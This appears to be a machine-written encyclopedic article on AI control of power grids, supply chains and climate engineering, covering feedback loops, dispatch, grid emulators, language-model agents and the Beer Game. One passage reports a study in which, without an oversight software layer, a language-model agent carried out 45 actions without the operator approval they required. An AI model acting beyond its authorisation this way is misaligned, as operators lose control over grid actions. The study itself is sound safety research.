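# AI coordination of supply chains, energy grids and climate engineering as a planet-scale control system

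## What a planet-scale control system would be

A planet-scale control system would use AI systems to jointly run the movement of goods, the supply of electricity and deliberate changes to the Earth's climate. No such system exists. The idea comes from control engineering, the discipline behind thermostats, cruise control and autopilots, and writers on the subject mostly ask whether the same methods could work on a whole planet.

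Parts of such a system already exist, at very different stages. Electricity is the furthest along. In many grids a central operator decides which power stations run and at what output, a task engineers call dispatch. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) still describes the human operators in control centres as the backbone of the work. In supply chains (the suppliers, factories, warehouses and carriers between raw material and buyer), companies have started to hand decisions to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (Gieger and Metzger, 2026) describes agents that detect a disruption, compare possible responses and carry one out within limits the company sets. Metzger works for SAP, which sells business software of this kind, a reason for some caution about the promised benefits.

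Control of the climate exists only in simulation. In *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) warmed the oceans of a simulated Earth by 4 °C and had a program choose, every eight simulated days, how much to cool five bands of sea. The program removed about 92% of the resulting warming over land by changing the sea temperature directly. The simulation contains no aircraft, ships or reflective particles.

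Nobody has put supply chains, energy grids and climate engineering under one control system, and experiments with one controller for several physical systems have been far smaller. In *A multi-domain physical AI agent for operating energy systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to operate a simulated nuclear reactor, a simulated steam turbine and a real laboratory generator that produces a few thousandths of a watt. The model did about as well as models trained for each device separately, and it ran the generator for 455 consecutive requests over almost 54 minutes. But each request named a single device, so the model never had to weigh the needs of one device against another's, as joint control would involve.

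### The control loop

A control loop measures a system, compares the measurement with the desired state, acts on the difference, then measures again. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online companion to a standard textbook, puts this cycle of sensing, computation and actuation at the centre of control engineering. The desired state is the target, which engineers call the setpoint. The controller is the person, rule or program that turns measurements into adjustments, and the actuator carries them out. In a heated room, the thermostat is the controller and the heater is the actuator.

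Suppose a room should be kept at 20 °C and loses 100 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. On a 5 °C day, the heater must supply 1,500 watts. One way to control the temperature is to calculate this output in advance, set the heater to that level and leave it there. *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) sums up this approach as "make a plan and execute it". Engineers call it open-loop or feedforward control, and a plainer name is prediction-only control. It works as long as the prediction holds. If the air outside drops to 0 °C, the room settles at 15 °C and stays there, because nothing connects the heater to a thermometer.

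Feedback makes that connection by adjusting the action according to its measured effect. If the heater supplies 900 watts for each degree the room is below target, whatever the weather, the room settles at 18 °C on the freezing day. At that temperature the heater supplies 1,800 watts, which matches the heat the room loses. This is better than 15 °C but still below target, a known weakness of corrections that are only proportional to the error. A controller that also adds up the error over time, and keeps raising the heat until the shortfall is gone, reaches 20 °C. Combining feedback with prediction also reduces the error. A heater that starts from the planned 1,500 watts and adds 900 for each degree of shortfall settles at 19.5 °C.

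Feedback can fail by overshooting. Peet's university lecture notes, *Control Systems*, give the example of adjusting a shower that is too cold. If you turn the knob too fast, you overshoot and the water gets too hot. A delay between the knob and the water makes this worse, because you correct for a temperature that is already out of date, and the water swings between too hot and too cold.

So far the room has only had a target. Many of the AI systems in this subject work from an objective function instead, a formula that scores outcomes and that the system tries to make as good as possible. For the room it might be

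J = (20 − T)² + w × P

where T is the temperature, P is the heater's power in kilowatts, w is the weight on saving energy, and a lower score is better. On the freezing day P equals T/10, and a little calculus puts the best temperature at 20 − w/20. With w at 20, the system holds the room at 19 °C. With w at 80, it holds the room at 16 °C. The physics is the same in both cases. Somebody picked a larger w.

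A constraint is a limit the controller may not cross, however much it would gain by doing so. If the room must be at least 18 °C, it stays at 18 °C even with w at 80. Grid operators face such constraints. *Assured autonomy* (2025) points out that matching supply and demand on average, or respecting the thermal limits of their lines most of the time, is not enough.

The choice of formula matters just as much in a simulated climate. Dubey and colleagues tried two formulas, neither of which included rainfall. When the formula scored only the average temperature over land, the program concentrated its cooling at the equator and left that region short of rain. When the formula also scored how temperature varied from place to place, the program reached a similar average temperature and rainfall was close to normal.

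### Coordination, optimisation and central control

Writing on planetary control often conflates coordination, optimisation and central control. Coordination means that many actors' decisions fit together. Optimisation means making some score as good as possible. Central control means that one controller, or one owner or supplier of controllers, decides what many actuators do.

Once everyone has adopted a technical standard, it can coordinate their work without anyone maximising a score or giving orders. Shipping lines, ports and railways use containers of the same few sizes, so a crane in Rotterdam can lift a box packed in Vietnam.

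In a market, every firm optimises for itself. The results often fit together because buyers cut back when prices rise, but this is not guaranteed. Gieger and Metzger warn that companies with similar data and similar optimisation logic could all go after the same suppliers, transport and stock. That would make a shortage worse, even though each company's software was doing its job well.

A command can centralise control without balancing supply and demand or optimising anything. If an energy ministry ordered every power station to run at 70% of capacity day and night, one body would be deciding for all of them. But supply would not match demand at three in the morning or at six in the evening, and the order would not maximise anything.

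The distinction between coordination and central control matters because most arguments for a planetary system support only coordination. Energy, freight and the climate affect one another, so it seems right that decisions about them should be compatible, but it does not follow that a single controller should make them all. Central control can also arise without anyone proposing it. If thousands of firms buy their purchasing agents from one supplier, that supplier's software controls a great many actuators, even though each firm regards itself as independent.

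### Advisory, supervised and autonomous operation

AI systems also differ in how much they do without a person. An advisory system recommends actions, and a person decides whether to take them. A supervised system acts, but a person can step in. An autonomous system acts without timely human review.

GridOptions is an advisory system. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission operator, a company that runs a high-voltage network. The tool gives engineers evidence for and against a range of possible actions. Its designers avoided a single recommendation because people tend either to accept such recommendations without checking them or to ignore them.

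Other papers use different labels. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) lists four modes of oversight for critical infrastructure. Under "human-in-the-loop", a person must approve any high-impact action before the system takes it, which is close to advisory operation. "Human-on-the-loop" is supervised operation. Full automation covers jobs such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds, where people are too slow. Under "human-in-command", people set the goals and limits and the AI works inside them. This last mode concerns who chooses the target, which people can do for a system at any level of autonomy. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) defines "in the loop" differently, counting anyone who influences most or all of the system's decisions, even without approving them.

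A system's speed can make any label for it misleading. A company might seat an operator beside a system that acts ten times a second and call the arrangement supervised. But if the operator needs twenty seconds to understand a problem, the system is autonomous in practice, because it takes two hundred actions in that time.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of steering a whole society by feedback is older than modern AI. Chile's Cybersyn project tried something like this for a national economy in the early 1970s. The idea of controlling a planet owes more to climate research. In *Geoengineering*, a 2014 conference paper, MacMartin, Kravitz and Keith called the deliberate cooling of the Earth "the largest control problem ever considered". They argued that a fixed plan for reflecting sunlight would miss its target, because climate models disagree by more than a factor of two about how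 much the Earth would eventually warm after the same rise in carbon dioxide. They proposed measuring the temperature and adjusting the amount of reflected sunlight over the years, and they built what they described as the first explicit feedback loop in a full climate model of atmosphere and ocean.

They also used optimisation to choose where and when to reduce sunlight. In their model, a uniform 2.5% cut in sunlight restored Arctic sea ice to its pre-industrial extent, and a cut averaging only 0.5% did the same when they concentrated it in the best latitudes and seasons. The proposal covered only the climate, not power stations or freight.

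*Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Donti and colleagues, 2019), a long survey of possible uses of AI, has a section titled "Engineering a planetary control system". The section is narrower than its title suggests. Rolnick and colleagues suggested using machine learning to build fast approximations of climate models, with error estimates, and using reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and reward) to decide where and when to release reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. They described this work as long-term and of uncertain impact, and declined to recommend any particular cooling technique. The survey covers electricity and supply chains elsewhere, as separate problems.

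The wider ambition came from essayists. Benjamin Bratton's 2021 essay *Planetary Sapience* argues that satellites, cables and data centres form a new sensory layer around the Earth, that people know about climate change because of it, and that they should now use it to deliberately "terraform" their own planet. It calls for computing to shift from predicting individual users' behaviour to serving long-term ecological goals. The essay names many means, including geoengineering, but no target or controller in the engineering sense. Long Now's *Children of a Modest Star*, an interview with Jonathan Blake and Nils Gilman about their book of that title, links the phrase "planetary sapience" to a different politics, in which local and planetary institutions share power and nation-states matter less.

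Gardels's late 2025 essay *The Infrastructure Of Planetary Sapience* treats Google's Earth AI and Microsoft's Aurora as early steps. Earth AI answers questions using satellite images, population data and environmental data, and Aurora forecasts weather, air quality and ocean waves. Both measure and predict, but neither has an actuator, so they could supply at most the first half of a control loop.

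Engineers have since returned to the idea with varying confidence. A formal proposal for feedback control of the combined human-Earth system appeared in 2024. In *Climate Science and Control Engineering*, Elsherif and Taha (2025) restated a range of climate problems as control problems but explicitly did not claim that this would be especially useful. *Save 2050* (2026) calls for a global self-regulating system that would model the Earth and its societies and feed its forecasts back into collective regulation. *Physical AI* (2026) imagines AI helping to run energy and infrastructure at planetary scale, but acknowledges that models cannot replace public decisions and urges particular care over climate intervention.

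The case for such a system is partly that people already alter the climate, mostly by accident, and will continue to do so whether or not anyone manages the effects. Supply chains, energy grids and the climate also interfere with one another. A drought can cut hydropower and, in the same month, leave rivers too shallow for the barges that carry fuel to other power stations. Separate operators each respond to their own part of the problem. A system that measured everything together might detect the problem early, correct its forecasting errors as results came in, and act faster than a series of committees could.

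One objection to a planet-scale control system is that its target would be hard to choose. Rolnick and colleagues think geoengineering most likely cannot preserve every important feature of the climate in every place, so any setting may help some regions at the expense of others, and no formula settles who should lose. The system could also respond badly to failures. Feedback ties together parts that used to behave independently, which FBSwiki lists as a drawback, and Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI systems struggle most in novel, spreading crises, where infrastructure needs help most. If people came to depend on artificial cooling, stopping it suddenly would cause fast, severe warming, known as termination shock.

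### Seconds, months and decades

The three domains run at very different speeds. Power generation on a grid must match customers' use at every moment, and operators solve scheduling problems that range from under a second to days ahead.

Goods move over days to months. According to Gieger and Metzger, companies that once took days to act on a disruption after detecting it can now do so in minutes. That covers only the decision; a container still takes weeks to cross the Pacific, and a new supplier may need months to begin deliveries. A purchasing agent can therefore issue many orders before the first one has a visible effect.

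The climate responds over years to decades. In simulations by MacMartin and colleagues, the controller adjusted the cooling once a year, using the previous year's average temperature, and held the target. When it adjusted every two years instead, the added delay made the temperature oscillate, as in the shower problem. The simulated Earth of Dubey and colleagues reached its target in only ten weeks, but they set the temperature of the slow-responding ocean by hand.

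These speeds limit how much a controller can learn from its own results. A climate controller that adjusts once a year needs thirty years to make as many corrections as a thermostat that checks the room every ten seconds can make in five minutes. A grid operator usually finds out within seconds whether an action worked, but a program that learns to steer the climate would have to be trained almost entirely on simulations and would inherit their errors.

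## AI in the running of electricity grids

An electricity grid is the closest working example of large-scale central control. PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, directs the high-voltage network for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026). PJM owns none of the power stations. Companies offer to generate at a price, and PJM's software picks among the offers and sends each station an output target. The Texas operator, ERCOT, manages about 1,250 generating units.

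Very little of the control of electricity grids uses AI. It relies on spinning generators, short formulas and conventional optimisation software. Most recent AI research is aimed at making parts of this older system faster or supplying them with recommendations.

### From inertia to dispatch

The generators in conventional power stations spin in step with one another, and their speed sets the frequency of the grid's alternating current. This frequency is 50 cycles per second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. When customers draw more power than the stations produce, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Operators therefore monitor the frequency to keep supply and demand in balance.

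The first layer of control has no controller at all. Heavy rotors resist changes in speed, a property called inertia, and as they slow they give up stored energy that fills the gap. Suppose a 1,000 MW power station fails on a 50 Hz grid whose rotors store 200,000 megawatt-seconds of energy. The frequency starts to fall at

f × P / (2 × E) = 50 × 1,000 / (2 × 200,000) = 0.125 Hz per second

where f is the normal frequency, P is the missing power and E is the stored energy. If nothing else acted and the fall kept that pace, the frequency would reach 49 Hz in eight seconds. At about that level, operators in continental Europe have equipment that starts cutting off customers automatically. With half the stored energy, it would take four seconds. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through electronics, which add no inertia of this kind, so a grid that relies on them leaves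 less time for the other layers.

The second layer is automatic frequency response. Within seconds, each participating station measures the frequency and raises its output in proportion to the fall. If the stations together add 5,000 MW for each hertz of fall, they replace the missing 1,000 MW when the frequency has dropped by 0.2 Hz, so it settles at 49.8 Hz. The remaining 0.2 Hz error arises in the same way as the error in the room whose heater responded only in proportion to the cold.

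Secondary control removes that error. A central computer adds it up over time and sends new output targets to selected power stations every few seconds, until the frequency is back at 50 Hz and the emergency reserve is free again. Dispatch comes last and is slower. In US markets the operator typically recalculates it every five minutes, in addition to a schedule made the day before for stations that take hours to start.

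So the most autonomous parts of the grid contain no AI. Their rules fit on one line, and engineers can test them thoroughly.

### Dispatch as an optimisation problem

In its simplest form, dispatch means choosing the outputs that minimise

c₁P₁ + c₂P₂ + … + cₙPₙ

where P is each station's output and c is its cost per megawatt-hour. The constraints are what make the problem hard. Power flowing into every junction must equal power flowing out. Each station has a minimum and a maximum output, and each line has a thermal limit, because an overloaded line heats up and sags. Voltages must stay close to their intended values, and the alternating current at the two ends of a line may not drift too far out of step. Engineers call the full version AC optimal power flow.

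A city that needs 1,000 MW might have one coal station and one gas station of 800 MW each. Each megawatt-hour from coal costs $30 and emits 1.0 tonne of carbon dioxide, while each megawatt-hour from gas costs $40 and emits 0.4 tonnes. With no carbon price, coal runs first. A carbon price of p dollars per tonne raises the cost of coal to 30 + p and the cost of gas to 40 + 0.4p, which are equal when p is about 16.7.

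| Carbon price per tonne | Coal, cost per MWh | Gas, cost per MWh | Coal output | Gas output | Emissions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $30.00 | $40.00 | 800 MW | 200 MW | 880 tonnes |
| $16 | $46.00 | $46.40 | 800 MW | 200 MW | 880 tonnes |
| $17 | $47.00 | $46.80 | 200 MW | 800 MW | 520 tonnes |

Climate policy affects this controller through a carbon price, which the government sets and the software adds to the cost of fuel. Generation can shift abruptly as the price rises. In this example, going from $0 to $16 changes nothing, but going to $17 moves 600 MW from coal to gas. A real grid has hundreds of stations with different costs, so the changes come in many smaller steps.

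Transmission limits can prevent a carbon price from shifting generation from coal to gas. If the line from the gas plant can carry only 500 MW, coal must supply the other 500 MW, however high the carbon price goes. At a carbon price of $20, coal costs $50 per MWh and gas $48, so lowering the line's limit by one megawatt would cost $2 an hour. That $2 is the limit's shadow price, the cost of tightening a constraint by one unit.

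Conventional software solves problems like this every day. AI could help by producing the forecasts that the software needs and by speeding up the full calculation, which is slow on a large grid.

### Forecasts

On a grid with 50,000 MW of demand, a 2% forecasting error is 1,000 MW, the output of a large power station. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools in use in Texas. One predicts how much energy the state's grid batteries hold, and the other predicts how much power large flexible customers will draw. Both update every hour and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. The tool averages forecasts from seven statistical models, and a neural network adds another forecast for some extreme weather.

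ERCOT's staff use these two tools to analyse problems in the electricity market, and neither sends charging commands to batteries. A poor forecast can still be expensive, but frequency response and secondary control are designed to correct the resulting imbalance, so forecasting is one of the safer uses for a learned model.

An optimiser given the wrong capacity for a line can run normally and still produce the wrong result. ERCOT found that most of its pricing anomalies came from erroneous inputs to the dispatch software, and that some could go unnoticed for more than six months. It was developing a machine-learning tool to find them.

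### Emulators for power flow

An emulator is a fast learned model that imitates a slow physical calculation. One could be useful to ERCOT, which has to limit how many simulations of equipment failures it runs in real time because they take so much computing.

Microsoft's GridSFM is an emulator for AC optimal power flow. *GridSFM* (2026) describes a model with 15 million parameters, small by the standards of language models, trained on more than 50 grid layouts. From a description of a grid and its demand, the model predicts the best dispatch in one pass, whereas a solver improves its answer over many rounds.

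*Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour, 2026) compared predictions from the public version of a grid foundation model with the answers of Ipopt, a standard solver. It used two synthetic grids, one modelled on Texas and one on South Carolina, with 500 situations for each. After extra training on 100 solved examples, the typical cost on the Texas grid came within 0.44% of the solver's. But 24.1% of the predictions overloaded at least one line. In a typical case, the power entering and leaving the worst junction also differed by 89 MW, compared with less than 0.001 MW for the solver.

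Training on 1,000 examples cut overloads on the Texas grid to 17.9% of cases, though the cost gap grew to 1.36%. On the South Carolina grid, every prediction from every version overloaded at least one part of the grid. The low cost gap is weak evidence that the emulator works, because a dispatch that exceeds line limits can use cheap power that a dispatch within those limits could not deliver.

Without extra training, the emulator took 1.3 seconds on the Texas grid, compared with 6.3 seconds for Ipopt, but the solver still had to repair the emulator's answer. Kemabonta and colleagues also used the emulator's predictions as a starting point for Ipopt, which made Ipopt 1.55 times as fast on the South Carolina grid. Starting from a standard simplified calculation without AI made it 1.48 times as fast. On the Texas grid, the simplified calculation was a slightly better starting point than the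 predictions of the emulator with the most training.

Better training may narrow the gap. *GridSFM* proposes running a physical power-flow calculation during the extra training, so that the model learns from violations of physics as well as from cost. Kemabonta and colleagues trained on solved examples, so their results may not apply to that method. Emulators that look safe on small test grids may also fail on grids the size of a state. *LUMINA* (2026) measured a combined score of constraint violations for another emulator, on test grids from 30 to 2,000 junctions. The score rose from about 0.06 on the smallest grid to 0.69 at 118 junctions and 15.4 at 500, then levelled off.

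### Rerouting power

When a line is close to its limit, an operator can pay one power station to produce less and another to produce more. Rerouting the power is cheaper. Switches inside a substation can connect lines in different combinations, which changes how power flows across the network. Choosing a combination is difficult because there are so many. A standard test grid with only 14 substations has 405 possible switching actions at each step.

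Much of the research on this problem grew out of Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of contests from 2019 to 2023 in which contestants wrote programs to operate a simulated grid. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulator, in which a program can change one substation at a time and an overloaded line disconnects automatically. Its power then shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn. The score is the time until a blackout. Reinforcement learning won several contests, but programs built on hand-written rules also finished in the top three.

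In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) reused the 14-substation grid from the first contest. They adapted AlphaZero, the method that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible future moves. Their program left the grid alone until a line neared its limit, then simulated up to 250 possible continuations before acting. Each test ran for 8,064 steps, or four weeks at five minutes a step.

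With no intervention, the grid ran for 10.5% of that time on average. One basic learning program did worse, keeping it running for 1.1%. The best earlier method reached 91.8%, and the adapted AlphaZero reached 98.4%.

Performance depended heavily on the objective function. The best version received a reward only for keeping the grid running. With a reward that combined several goals, the average peak fell to 4,484 steps, a little over half the test, because the program received a less clear signal.

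A survival rate of 98.4% is excellent for a benchmark but far too low for a real network, because some of the simulated months ended in a blackout. Real transmission grids also have thousands of junctions, far more than the small grid Zetto and colleagues chose for comparing designs. They conclude that reinforcement learning is not enough without rules from power engineering.

### Home batteries and cars

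Homes add a very large number of small actuators. A million electric cars charging at 7 kW each together draw 7,000 MW, as much as a large city. If software schedules them all to charge in the cheapest hour, it creates a new peak in that hour. A better controller staggers them by solving an optimisation problem much like dispatch. It minimises the cost of charging while making sure that every car is ready by the time its owner leaves and that no neighbourhood transformer is overloaded.

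Usually a utility or a private company, rather than the grid operator, bundles thousands of these devices and sends them signals. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, utilities already use deep learning for this bundling and for programs that shift customers' demand. Because others control the devices, part of the operator's job is to predict what their controllers will do. ERCOT lists forecasting how customers will respond to prices as a possible future use of machine learning.

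Language models can do simplified versions of the scheduling. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) contains 41 kinds of power-engineering task, including some about batteries and cars that feed power back to the grid. A program recalculates the physics of each answer and ignores the explanation, so an impossible plan gets no credit for being well explained. The strongest agents came close to the top score, and a smaller open model scored lower. But the checks use compact formulas instead of a full grid simulator, so a high score is better evidence of engineering knowledge than of the ability to run a neighbourhood's batteries.

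### Language-model agents for operators

Trashchenkov describes work on language-model agents for power systems as almost entirely experimental. A typical agent reads a request in ordinary language, chooses an engineering program to do all the calculations, runs it and explains the result.

Such an agent can also work in a feedback loop. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that disconnects a line in a simulated grid and finds the voltage too high at two junctions. It lowers the generators' voltage targets, reruns the calculation and confirms that both voltages are back within limits. The feedback in this example comes from a simulation rather than a real grid.

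In the most detailed recent test, *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) connected language models to a digital twin, a simulation that takes in measurements from the real network, of the Greek transmission network. A layer of ordinary software between the models and the simulation applies four rules. The agent may use only approved tools and may take only a limited number of steps. An operator must approve any action with outside effects. Every number the operator reads must come from the engineering software, never from the language model.

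The study ran its main model five times on each of 118 tasks, including some designed to trick it. The agent completed 93.7% of the 590 runs successfully. All four rules held in every run, and also in 1,416 runs across four models. When the layer was removed, the same model carried out, without authorisation, all 45 actions that should have required it, and engineering results backed the numbers in only 39.2% of its answers.

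Safety in this experiment came from the software around the language model, and changing the model made no difference. This is encouraging for operators, who can inspect ordinary software more easily than a neural network. But the rules guarantee only that someone approved an action, and a tired operator can approve a bad switching plan.

### What operators use in late 2026

The best-documented uses of AI on the grid are in planning, paperwork and advice, where a person acts on the output. In the United States, much of the new money comes through the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that the Department of Energy (DOE) launched in November 2025 to apply AI to science and engineering. DOE's *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy* sets targets of making grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improving cost and reliability by at least 10%.

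Arizona State University and the University of California, San Diego aim to build a system that assesses stresses on the grid and offers solutions to operators, according to KJZZ's *ASU researchers to lead team that wants to build AI* (2026). Brookhaven Lab leads a three-year, $14 million research project to build a model that can simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours. That speed would be useful for planning if the scenarios stay within the limits that GridSFM's predictions broke.

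The most active area is the interconnection study, in which an operator works out how a new power station or data centre would affect the grid before it may connect. Hamann, an AI researcher quoted in Brookhaven Lab's *Stony Brook AI Expert Highlights Grid Innovation at Genesis Mission Summit*, said that simulations for data centres take months or years without AI and now take minutes. The whole process is still much slower. The grid operator PJM received 811 proposals by April 2026 and accepted 715 for study, and it expects the reviews to take one to two years.

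PJM uses an AI tool called HyperQ, from Google's sister company Tapestry, to help review the applications. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog*, an article Google paid for, says the tool checks documents of up to 6,000 pages in minutes, including company letterheads and handwritten signatures. This could save engineers much dull work. PJM says only that it will evaluate the tool's effect during the current round.

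Some of the largest gains may not need a learned model. Utility Dive reports that David Rosner, a federal energy commissioner, cited a study of new grid connections that took the Midwestern operator MISO two years by hand. He said automation software reproduced it in 10 days, with largely similar results.

ERCOT has a similar backlog. Its process suited 40 to 50 large projects, but it received 225 new requests in 2025, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. The study for one data centre can be out of date almost as soon as it is finished, because others have joined the queue. ERCOT created a department for data and AI in January 2026, and by December it was working with MIT on machine learning for connection planning.

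The clearest case in Europe is GridOptions, the advisory tool introduced earlier, which the Dutch transmission operator TenneT developed for its own control room. In China, engineers had connected a similar tool, a prototype reinforcement-learning program, to the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu provincial company by 2020. It read the state of the network every five minutes and suggested changes to keep voltages in range and reduce losses.

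Regulators do not know all the ways utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list, within 60 days, every use of AI in their operations. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that the commission worries about invented answers, cyberattacks and systems that break down in unfamiliar conditions. The publicly known uses are modest. Con Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service and inspections. National Grid uses it to find capacity for large new customers, and the New York Power Authority uses it to examine drone images of vegetation near its lines.

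### Why utilities hold back

Utilities are cautious about new technology. Roberts (2026) writes in *Why can't utilities innovate?* that every utility wants to be third in line to try it, because the first has to take the risks and work out the procedures. The experiments give some basis for that caution, since an emulator that saves five seconds but overloads a line in a quarter of cases is a poor choice for a company whose main duty is to supply power reliably.

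ERCOT lists more mundane obstacles, which even much better models would not remove. Much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent or scattered across departments. It has mostly hired people for their knowledge of power systems, and few of them are ready to build machine-learning tools. Security standards for critical infrastructure limit its use of cloud computing, which other industries rely on for heavy calculation.

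ERCOT also says adoption has been slow partly because engineers cannot easily see why a model gave a particular answer. The problem is worse after an accident, because investigators can rerun a conventional solver on the same data and get the same dispatch, but they may have neither the exact inputs to an AI system nor a reliable way to reproduce its output. An expert quoted by Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, said that most utilities could not reconstruct what such a system had read, what it had done and why.

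Better records can solve part of this. Mylonas and colleagues' software layer logs each tool the agent used, the data it supplied, the result and the operator's approval. An investigator could use that log to establish what the agent did, but not why the language model chose one tool over another.

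## AI agents in supply chains

No one can see a whole supply chain and tell each firm what to produce, as a grid operator can with a network of power stations. A shirt may pass through a cotton farm, a spinning mill, a sewing factory, a shipping line, a wholesaler and a shop, each with a different owner. Each firm knows its own stock and costs and has reasons to keep them private, since a supplier who learns that a customer is about to run out can charge more. The firms' interests also conflict, because they all benefit if someone in the chain keeps spare stock, but each would prefer someone else to pay for it.

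Supply chains are also harder to measure than power grids. Any power station can detect a shortfall from the grid's frequency, but a manufacturer learns about consumer demand mainly from the orders it receives, which several firms have already adjusted to suit themselves. Goods are, however, cheaper to store than electricity.

### The Beer Game

The bullwhip effect occurs when swings in orders grow as they pass up a supply chain. According to *The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, executives at Procter & Gamble coined the term. Parents bought the company's Pampers nappies at a fairly steady rate, but retailers' orders fluctuated, and wholesalers' orders to the company fluctuated even more.

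Business schools teach the effect with the Beer Game, which MIT developed. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) describes the rules. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they ship what they can to their customer and decide how much to order from their supplier. Deliveries arrive about four weeks after they are ordered. The team pays $0.50 a week for every case in stock and $1 a week for every case it owes. Only the retailer sees what the public buys, and the players may not talk to each other. The public buys four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week for the rest of the game.

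Sterman analysed eleven games played by students and executives. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. Their variance, a measure of how widely they varied, was 5.5 times that of the retailers' orders. The average team's costs were ten times what they would have been under a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings.

The trouble starts when the retailer's stock falls. The retailer orders more, nothing arrives for weeks, and so the retailer orders more again. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter walks past. A simple rule explained most of what the players did:

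order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × goods on order)

where a is how quickly the player corrects a gap and b is the share of the goods on order that the player takes into account. The best value of b is 1. The players averaged 0.34, so they ignored about two-thirds of the beer already on its way. Most of them blamed the customers for the swings.

Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested whether ignorance of demand causes the bullwhip effect. They told 44 students in a supply chain game exactly how demand would vary, and the effect persisted. They gave another 44 students the same information and also showed them everyone's stock. This steadied the orders of players far from the customer, but the players still neglected goods already on order.

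### What forecasting adds and what sharing removes

Careful firms with no such bias can still cause a bullwhip effect, because ordinary forecasting is enough. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, studied a retailer that keeps enough stock, on hand and on order, to cover the delivery time. It forecasts demand by averaging recent periods. Each week it orders what it has just sold, plus any change in its target:

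order = (1 + L/p) × newest demand − (L/p) × oldest demand

where L is the lead time (the wait for a delivery), p is the number of periods in the average, and the oldest demand is the one that has just dropped out of that average.

Suppose L is 2 weeks, p is 5 weeks and the shop normally sells 100 units a week. One week it sells 110. The average rises by 2 and the target by 4, so the shop orders 114. When the busy week drops out of the average, the shop orders 96. A single 10-unit rise in sales has led to one order 14 units above normal and another 4 units below.

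If demand in one week is independent of demand in the next, the variances of the two terms add up. The variance of orders is then at least

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

times the variance of demand. With L = 2 and p = 5 the factor is 2.12. It is a minimum because a retailer that also adjusts its safety stock to recent swings will amplify them further. The result assumes that the retailer can return surplus goods for free, but simulations without that assumption gave similar answers.

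Averaging over 20 weeks lowers the factor to 1.22 but slows the response to real changes in demand. A retailer that never updates its target has a factor of exactly 1.

When each firm sees only its own customer's orders, the factors multiply along the chain. When the retailer shares its sales data with everyone, the lead times add up instead, and the total goes into the formula once. For four firms with L = 2 and p = 5, the results are:

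| Firm | Order variance without shared data | With shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Wholesaler | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Distributor | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| Factory | 20.2 | 9.3 |

Sharing data more than halves the swings at the factory, but they are still nine times as large as the swings in customer demand. They persist because the delays remain, and every firm still adjusts a stock target that has to cover them. The retailer supplies the data, but its own orders are no steadier than before. So in a chain with many owners, the firm with the most useful information may have the least reason to share it.

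### Language models as managers

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced the players with language model agents, one for each of the four jobs. In a 20-week game, student teams spent $3,207 on average, agents running on GPT-5 mini spent $2,142, and agents running on the older GPT-4o mini spent $7,093.

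The comparison makes GPT-5 mini look better than it should, because a few disastrous teams raise the students' average spending. Seven of the eleven student teams in that average spent less than $2,142. The evidence that a model can beat people is stronger for Qwen-3 4B, a small open model. In a 25-week game it spent $1,585 on average, about the same as the best of the six student teams that Long and colleagues counted.

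The agents were also erratic. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged $3,927 over 30 identical 25-week games but reached $8,644 in the worst one. Differences between identical games grew from the retailer up to the factory, and they appeared even when customers bought four cases every week. Long and colleagues took a majority vote among 100 answers for each Qwen order, but this did not help because the agents had no sound ordering rule and more samples mostly repeated the same mistakes.

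Capping each agent's total spending did help, cutting Qwen's average cost by 22% and its worst-case cost by 45%. Reinforcement learning also helped, and by more. Long and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen on games from all four positions, then ran it separately at each firm with only local information. The average cost fell to $952, well below that of any student team. When they trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training.

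Long and colleagues credit the gain to system-wide cost information. But in the version they report, each agent's reward also came from its own costs, so pooling experience from all four firms may matter more than a common objective.

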